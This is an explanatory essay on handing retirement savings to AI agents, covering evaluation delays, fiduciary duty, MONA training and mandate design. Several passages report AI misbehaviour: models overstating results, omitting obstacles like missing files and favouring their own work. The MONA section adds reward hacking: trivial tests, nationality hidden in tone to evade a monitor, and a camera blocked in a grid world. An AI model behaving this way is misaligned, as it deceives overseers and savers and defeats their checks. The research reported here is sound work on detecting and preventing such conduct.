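Principals who judge an agent on its early results may dismiss a good one. Those who wait may stay with a bad one until it is too late to recover. Suppose a good agent beats an index fund by 2 points a year, a bad one trails it by 2 points, and both have noise of 6. A principal decides in advance to dismiss the agent if it is behind the index fund after a certain number of years:

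| Years before the principal decides | Chance of dismissing a good agent | Wealth lost by then with a bad agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 2% |
| 5 | 23% | 9% |
| 10 | 15% | 17% |
| 20 | 7% | 32% |
| 36 | 2% | 50% |

(The last column compares an average return of 3% with the 5% that the index fund earns.)

Agents who expect principals to judge them early have a reason to avoid good long-term plans. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, explain this with traders who buy an asset where it is cheap and sell an equivalent one where it is expensive. Suppose the same contract on German bonds costs 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt would make 5,000 marks once the prices meet. If the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader has lost 5,000 marks for now, but anyone making the trade at the new prices can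 expect to gain 10,000.

Traders using their own money might put more into the trade at that point. But most use other people's, and their investors see only the loss. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a return of x (0.9 for a loss of 10%) multiplies the money a trader manages by

kx + 1 − k

where k measures how strongly investors react. If k is 1, the trader loses only the 10%. If k is 3, investors withdraw another 20%, and the trader has 30% less to invest just when the opportunity is best. Traders who fear this take smaller positions from the start.

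The investors in this model are rational to doubt a trader after a loss, because they can't tell whether it came from bad luck, a widening gap in prices or a lack of ability. Linnainmaa and Moreira find that these doubts reinforce themselves. When skilled managers try to look good early, a poor early result becomes stronger evidence against a manager, which gives skilled managers even more reason to try.

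Many hedge funds respond with a lock-up, which stops investors from withdrawing for an initial period. This gives a skilled manager time for a long-term trade, but it also traps investors who picked an unskilled one. Linnainmaa and Moreira fitted their model to hedge fund data and estimated that, even with the best possible lock-up, the average new manager gave up 1.46 percentage points of expected return a year to look better in the short run. Among managers who survived the first year, the loss fell to 0.8 points.

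An AI agent can favor short-term results even if it doesn't fear dismissal. If customers choose agents by their recent results, providers will train agents to do well in the short term, much as executives cut research spending to meet profit targets.

### Progress reports written by the agent

A principal who can't wait for the outcome needs evidence along the way, and much of it will come from the agent. Current agents don't judge their own work reliably. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own work. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects, and Epoch held the models to the standards it expects of people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on average.

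Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. Epoch's staff could see this bias because they graded the work by hand and knew what good work looked like. A saver who asked an agent to compare its own investment plan with a human adviser's might not notice it.

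Models can also exaggerate their achievements. In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), Epoch asked two earlier models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results.

An agent can mislead its principal as much by leaving something out as by exaggerating. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, it reported that in two tests they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. But someone has to discover an omission before they can write an instruction against it. Programmers may notice a missing file within hours, but if a savings agent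 couldn't get a new valuation for a private investment and reused the old one without saying so, its principal might not find out until they tried to sell.

### Principals who can no longer check

Years of successful delegation can leave a principal less able to judge the agent. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe this as "failure by success". A government that hands routine decisions to AI may save money at first. Over time it loses the staff who knew how to do the work, and so loses the ability to judge the system or take the work back. A formal right of appeal may remain, but the officials who hear appeals may lack the time to examine a case or may trust the machine without checking.

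Wuttke and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,198 people in Britain to test how people react to these risks. Each participant read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some descriptions said that people did the work, some said that AI did it with clear benefits, and others described those benefits but added a warning.

| What people read | Feeling of lost control, from 1 to 7 |
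|---|---|
| People do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 4.50 |
| The same, with a warning that AI decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| The same, with a warning about dependence on AI | 5.43 |
| The same, with a warning that AI decisions are hard to understand | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits alone raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but each warning pushed it below the level for human officials. The experiment measured how people felt, not whether any government had lost its skills, but it suggests that once someone points out the danger, people care about being able to reverse a delegation. A saver whose agent has done well for twenty years may never get that warning, and may no longer know which accounts they have or what a reasonable fee is.

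Switching agents can also become more expensive over time. Suppose an account holds $500,000, of which $200,000 is in a project that only the current agent can finish. The project would sell today for half its value, so dismissing the agent costs $100,000. If a bad agent loses 2% of the account a year, or about $10,000, dismissal takes ten years to pay for itself, even if the principal is certain that the agent is bad. If the principal thinks there is an even chance that the agent is bad, dismissal takes twenty years to pay for itself. If the agent had invested in the project gradually, dismissal would have been cheap early on, when the principal had the least evidence.

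### Why involvement can create too much trust

One way to stay informed is to help shape the agent. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in Britain, using agents meant to represent their views on household energy. An AI model wrote a description of each person based on survey answers. In interviews of about an hour, participants corrected their descriptions, answered three test questions and compared their answers with their agent's. When the answers differed substantially, Fell updated the description and repeated the test.

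Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Fell then asked the participants and their agents new questions separately. Some agents agreed with their owners on nearly everything, and others on almost nothing. The agents' answers were more alike than the people's and were never neutral, while some people's were. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on slowing electric car charging when renewable power was scarce, the agent was in favor and the owner against.

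The agents did best on questions where most people agreed and the personal description therefore mattered least. No participant could see this, because each saw only their own agent. Most tests also ended with a good answer because Fell had corrected the bad ones. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Twelve people and one model are too few to measure how common the problem is, and people's own views on unfamiliar questions change from week to week. But the same process could mislead a saver who spent an evening writing instructions with an agent and correcting its mistakes. The saver would probably trust the agent more afterwards, even if it still leaned towards an investment that agents for its provider's other customers also favored.

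### Tests that nobody could give a human manager

Software is in some ways easier to test than a human manager. A provider can run an agent through a thousand simulated 36-year histories within days. It can also test the agent's conduct without waiting for any investment to pay off. For example, it can tell the agent that its principal has five years to live and see whether the agent suggests spending more.

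Such tests may be the only long record an AI agent ever has. The leading models in Epoch's October test, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had successors by November. Thirty-six years of real results would come from dozens of models, and the early results would be weak evidence of how the latest model behaves.

But good results in a simulation are evidence only about worlds like the simulated one. A model tested on real history may have read about the 2008 crash during training, so it could avoid the crash without being good at forecasting. Invented histories avoid this problem but depend on assumptions about the future. An agent that can tell a simulation from a real account might also behave better in the simulation.

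Copies that manage many real accounts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they tend to buy the same things and share their luck. If shared luck causes half of the variance in each account's results, even a million accounts shorten the 36-year wait only to about 18 years. If it causes a tenth, the wait falls to about four years.

Copying could make an agent easier to replace. A copy would have all the original's information about a half-finished project, so the principal could shut the original down without losing the project. But the copy would have the same faults. A different model might be a better successor if it had access to a complete record of what the first one read and did, which no human manager leaves.

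Researchers can also look inside a model, as they did when they found and changed a preference for long-term answers in the small Qwen model. This could eventually provide evidence about an agent's goals that doesn't depend on its results or reports. But being able to steer a small model's answers doesn't yet let anyone verify what a large model will do with someone's savings over thirty years.

### Rewarding the plan instead of the outcome

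Developers could avoid part of the problem by training agents differently. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions, and training makes the ones that lead to high rewards more likely. The model may learn to earn rewards in ways its developers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. A hack that takes several steps is especially hard to spot, because each step can look harmless.

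Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that removes the incentive for hacks of this kind. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by the reward it brings now and all the later rewards it leads to:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor, like the δ of a human saver. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, sets γ to zero and adds an overseer's judgment, A, of how useful the action will be later:

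r₀ + A

The overseer makes this judgment without seeing the action's results. An agent trained this way can still act patiently, but the patience comes from the overseer. The agent would learn to save $500 this month because the overseer approves of saving, and it would get no reward for the size of the balance in thirty years. Training therefore gives it no incentive to take a step now that would let it inflate the balance later.

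Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which its poor code could pass. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on a thorough set that neither agent had seen.

In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The ordinary agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more critically when the applicant was English instead of Welsh, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA agent didn't learn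 to do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

The third setting was a simple grid world in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task after the first box went in. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. It could still learn to do so when some of the overseer's judgments were wrong.

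The overseer has to judge the plan before seeing its results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. As a result, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its tone. Simulated histories could cause the same problem if a provider used their outcomes to reward an agent in training instead of only to test it.

MONA agents almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary ones, because they don't learn good plans that the overseer can't recognize as good. For example, in 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose mistakes do limited damage, but they want developers to understand the method before they need it.

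A saver would miss any good investment that the overseer found too strange to approve. If this lowered human returns by half a percentage point a year, and humans otherwise matched the patient holders' saving and returns, the human share of wealth would take about 440 years to fall from 90% to 50%.

MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to make a plan sound better than it is, because approval is part of its reward. It can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, but signing a fifty-year contract is a single step, even though its consequences last for decades. The overseer during training would also normally work for the provider, so a patient agent would learn to make plans the provider approved of.

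## Which terms of delegation keep the gains with the principal?

A saver usually can't choose how a provider trains its agent, but can choose the terms on which the agent handles their money. The broadest term is a duty of loyalty, which forbids the agent to put its own interests or anyone else's ahead of the principal's. It is meant to prevent hidden commissions and steering. The duty doesn't make the agent less patient, since a loyal agent can still wait for decades. Some American financial advisers already owe their clients this duty, so researchers can measure its value to clients.

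### What a duty of loyalty earns

States differ in how far their courts impose a fiduciary duty on people who sell annuities. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) used these differences to study sales of deferred annuities, in which a saver pays an insurer now for income later. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points. If that gain lasted for 20 years, $100,000 would grow to $278,000 at 5.25% a year, rather than $265,000 at 5%.

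The duty also cut the number of affected firms entering the market by 16%. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that it raised firms' fixed costs, which on its own would keep out good firms as well as bad ones, but that it also made low-quality advice more expensive to give. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter.

Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling higher-expense variable annuities, whose value depends on the underlying investments. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) found that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. After the US Department of Labor proposed a duty of loyalty for brokers in 2016, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%.

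A trade association for the annuity industry disputed that the rule was responsible, citing several other factors that it said had contributed to the decline in variable annuity sales, including the pandemic, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. But the pandemic began four years after the proposal, and a general decline wouldn't explain why sales also became more sensitive to expenses, as Egan and colleagues found. A federal court struck the rule down in 2018.

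### Applying the law of agency to software

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines how American agency law might apply to AI. The duty of loyalty forbids an agent from profiting from the principal's transactions, helping the other side, competing with the principal, or using the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else. A savings agent would breach this duty if it took a commission on a fund, because it would be profiting from the saver's transaction. Using the saver's bank records to train the provider's new model could also be a breach, because those records are confidential.

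Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. Whether or not they do, they aren't loyal to their users by default, because companies build them for profit. One possible remedy is to presume an agent is disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user.

The law also limits agents to the authority their principals give them, which is often vague. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000, but doesn't say which products or methods are acceptable. Similarly, "Save for my retirement" doesn't specify how much risk to take or when the money should come back. Legally, a human agent should interpret such instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, which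 would make them ask more often.

A human agent can generally appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when they can't reach the principal. An AI agent can create subagents in seconds, so a saver should specify which jobs it may pass on.

Kolt doubts that bonuses or monitoring will work well on AI agents. Training software to seek money would create a conflict of interest, and many of its failures will come from incompetence, which a bonus can't fix. People can't follow everything a fast agent does, and an AI monitor may have the same weaknesses as the agent it monitors.

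### Permissions that run out

Technical limits can work whatever the agent's motives are. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes giving an agent access to sensitive systems only for as long as a task lasts. The agent could pass on to a subagent only the access that the subagent's part of the task requires. Software would cancel everyone's access if an agent's reputation dropped suddenly or its behavior looked suspicious.

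Long chains of subagents make it hard to say who is responsible for a loss. The framework would place "liability firebreaks" along the chain, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the principal for new authority. The principal could also change agents partway through a job, and the contract could name a backup.

Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting a job into pieces until someone can verify each one. This suits routine saving, because anyone can check that an agent moved $500 on payday and bought a low-fee fund. But the longest tasks they describe take days or weeks. Nobody can verify a thirty-year investment that quickly, so a saver who applied the rule strictly would have to give up such investments.

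### Who holds the money and when it comes back

A bank or broker that is independent of the agent's provider should hold the investments in the principal's name. The agent can then place trades but can't take the money or fake an account statement. Bernard Madoff's firm both managed its clients' money and held it, so it could report trades it had never made. Clients lost more than $17 billion of their deposits, although a trustee later recovered most of it. Independent custody barely limits how patiently the agent can invest, since a custodian can hold shares for decades.

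Legal ownership doesn't ensure that the principal ever gets to spend the money, so the mandate also needs a payout rule. American private foundations have had one since 1969, when Congress acted against foundations that got tax breaks but gave little to charity. They must spend about 5% of the value of their investments each year. A foundation that spends too little owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and then 100% if it still doesn't make up the shortfall. Checking compliance requires only valuing the foundation's assets and adding up what it spent, without judging its plans.

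Some of a foundation's running costs count towards its 5% payout requirement. A similar rule for savers should count only money that reaches the saver, because otherwise the provider could meet the target with its own fees.

The more an agent pays out, the less it can save for later. At a 5% return, $1 million would grow to $3.2 million in 30 years if the agent paid out 1% a year, but wouldn't grow at all if it paid out 5%. People who are still working can avoid this lost growth by starting payouts at retirement. American law makes owners of most tax-deferred retirement accounts withdraw about 3.8% at age 73, rising to 8.2% at 90. The rising rate suits people who want to spend their savings in their lifetime, although owners can still save what they withdraw elsewhere.

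Under a payout rule, a principal can go decades without discovering that the agent has bought investments nobody will buy from them. The agent that put $200,000 of a $950,000 account into fifty-year computing contracts could pay out $47,500 a year from the other $750,000 for about 32 years. A cap on assets that the principal can't sell quickly would reveal the problem much sooner, but it would also rule out some profitable long projects.

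### Notice for withdrawals, none for dismissal

A notice period stops an impulse but not a considered decision. A month's notice was enough for the present-biased saver who wanted $100 immediately instead of $120 a year later. It wouldn't stop someone with no present bias who values a dollar next year at 80 cents. To them the $120 is worth $96, so they will still want the $100 when the month is over. Most of the evidence for notice periods is indirect, such as Save More Tomorrow's success in getting people to decide early.

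A longer notice period also holds up against a temptation that lasts for months, such as a craze for a new investment. But if it applies to dismissing the agent as well, it gives a bad one more time to do damage. On a $300,000 account, the losses during the notice period would be:

| Notice before dismissal | Agent loses 2% a year | Agent loses 2% a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| One month | $500 | $6,000 |
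| One year | $6,000 | $65,000 |
| Five years | $29,000 | $211,000 |

Savers can avoid most of this conflict by choosing terms that require notice to withdraw money but not to dismiss the agent. The custodian would enforce the notice period, and the money could stay in an index fund until the saver chose another agent.

### Renewal and moving to another provider

An expiry date makes the saver reconsider an agent they might otherwise keep out of inertia, but it can also interrupt their deposits. If the whole plan expired every year and the saver took three months to renew it, they would miss a quarter of their deposits. It is better if only the agent's appointment expires. If the saver then does nothing, the custodian can continue the deposits into an index fund, so inertia benefits the saver instead of the provider.

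This matters only if switching providers is easy. American brokers can usually transfer ordinary shares and funds to a rival in about a week, but they often can't transfer their in-house funds. A mandate that excludes the provider's in-house funds therefore makes the account easier to move.

The saver also needs to be able to take their instructions and a record of past decisions to a new agent. Models can interpret the same instructions differently, so the saver could first ask the new agent what it would have done in a few earlier cases. Switching agents weakens the commitment if a tempted saver can move to a provider with no notice period, so the original notice period should still apply to the money after the switch.

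### Paying the agent and checking its work

A bonus for good results can influence the provider even if it has no effect on the software, but it can also reward gambling. Suppose a provider keeps 10% of any return above an index and pays nothing when the return falls short. If its agent bets a $300,000 account on an even chance of gaining or losing 10%, the provider's expected bonus is $1,500, while the saver's expected gain before fees is zero. American law generally limits such bonuses to wealthy clients. Mutual funds that charge performance fees must lower them after bad results by as much as they raise them after good ones.

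Even a symmetric bonus mostly rewards luck over short periods, because skill takes decades to detect. Paying the provider from the saver's retirement income would reward the right outcome, but the provider would have to wait. A provider that needs a 10% annual return would want about $17 in 30 years instead of $1 today. To a saver who earns 5%, that $17 is worth about $4 now. A flat fee is cheaper and gives the provider no reason to discourage withdrawals, but it doesn't reward good work, so the saver still has to check the agent and be willing to replace it.

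Whoever checks the agent shouldn't depend on the provider for income. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a similar change in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement may not have come from the pay alone.

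An independent reviewer could check a savings agent's fees, holdings and valuations each year, without waiting to see whether its investments succeed. A human reviewer may be too expensive for one small account, but many savers could share a reviewer.

### What regulators have done in 2026

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans rules covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The FCA works with three other regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In October, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) outlined how existing law applies to personal agents. In November, the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers setting out what the regulators expect of firms that launch these agents.

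The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed about a week later. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions. Some products may need authorization at launch, and others may need it later as they change.

The US Federal Trade Commission's position is that companies are liable under consumer protection law for what their agents do, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents that would have to act like fiduciaries, owing users a duty of loyalty, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

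Responsibility for losses remains uncertain. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* argues that regulation hasn't caught up with fraudsters who trick an agent instead of its owner. Banks also have trouble telling whether an agent has exceeded its instructions, because they may see what it spent but not what the customer authorized (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). A saver can reduce this problem by giving the mandate's limits to the custodian as well as the agent.

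### A mandate for one saver

Suppose a 37-year-old wants to retire at 67 and can save $500 a month. Their mandate might read:

| Term | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Amount | Deposit $500 a month. I can raise this immediately or lower it with a month's notice. |
| Purpose | Pay for my life from 67 to 95. Don't try to maximize the final balance. |
| Holdings | My custodian holds everything in my name. Keep at least 90% in assets I can sell within a week, and buy none of the provider's own funds. |
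| Payout | From 67, pay me a yearly income that would use up the account by 95. Recalculate it every year. |
| Emergency release | Release up to $3,000 on request, once every three years. The custodian can release more for illness, job loss or eviction. |
| Notice period | Other withdrawals take three months. I can dismiss the agent immediately. |
| Renewal | The agent's appointment ends every two years, after an independent review. If I do nothing, the custodian continues my deposits into an index fund. |
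| Succession | If I lose capacity, the person I have named takes over. If I die, the agent stops trading and my executor takes control. |
| Fee | $10 a month, with no commissions. |

At 5% a year, ignoring inflation and tax, the deposits would grow to about $408,000 by age 67 and then pay about $27,000 a year. Paying the flat fee out of the account would reduce the balance at 67 by about $8,000, compared with about $21,000 for a fee of 0.3% of assets. The flat fee would be higher at first, though, at about 2% of the balance at the end of the first year.

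The emergency release weakens the commitment because nobody checks the reason for the first $3,000. If the saver took it every three years for a holiday, they would still retire with about $345,000. In return, they could pay for a broken furnace without giving anyone their private records. Larger releases need evidence, so the custodian may sometimes refuse money for a real emergency.

Three months' notice would be too long for a saver who learned at 50 that they had five years to live, since it would take up a twentieth of their remaining life. The illness clause lets the custodian waive the notice. The custodian shouldn't earn a fee for doing so, or it could profit by selling early release.

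The saver may also want to correct the mandate itself. If $500 a month turned out to be too much, they would have to make at least one more deposit before the lower amount took effect, and might have to borrow to make it. Letting them cut the deposit immediately would fix the mistake sooner, but would also let them cut it whenever they wanted a holiday. The month's notice limits the mistake to about one deposit they can't afford, while a year's notice could force them to make $6,000 in such deposits.
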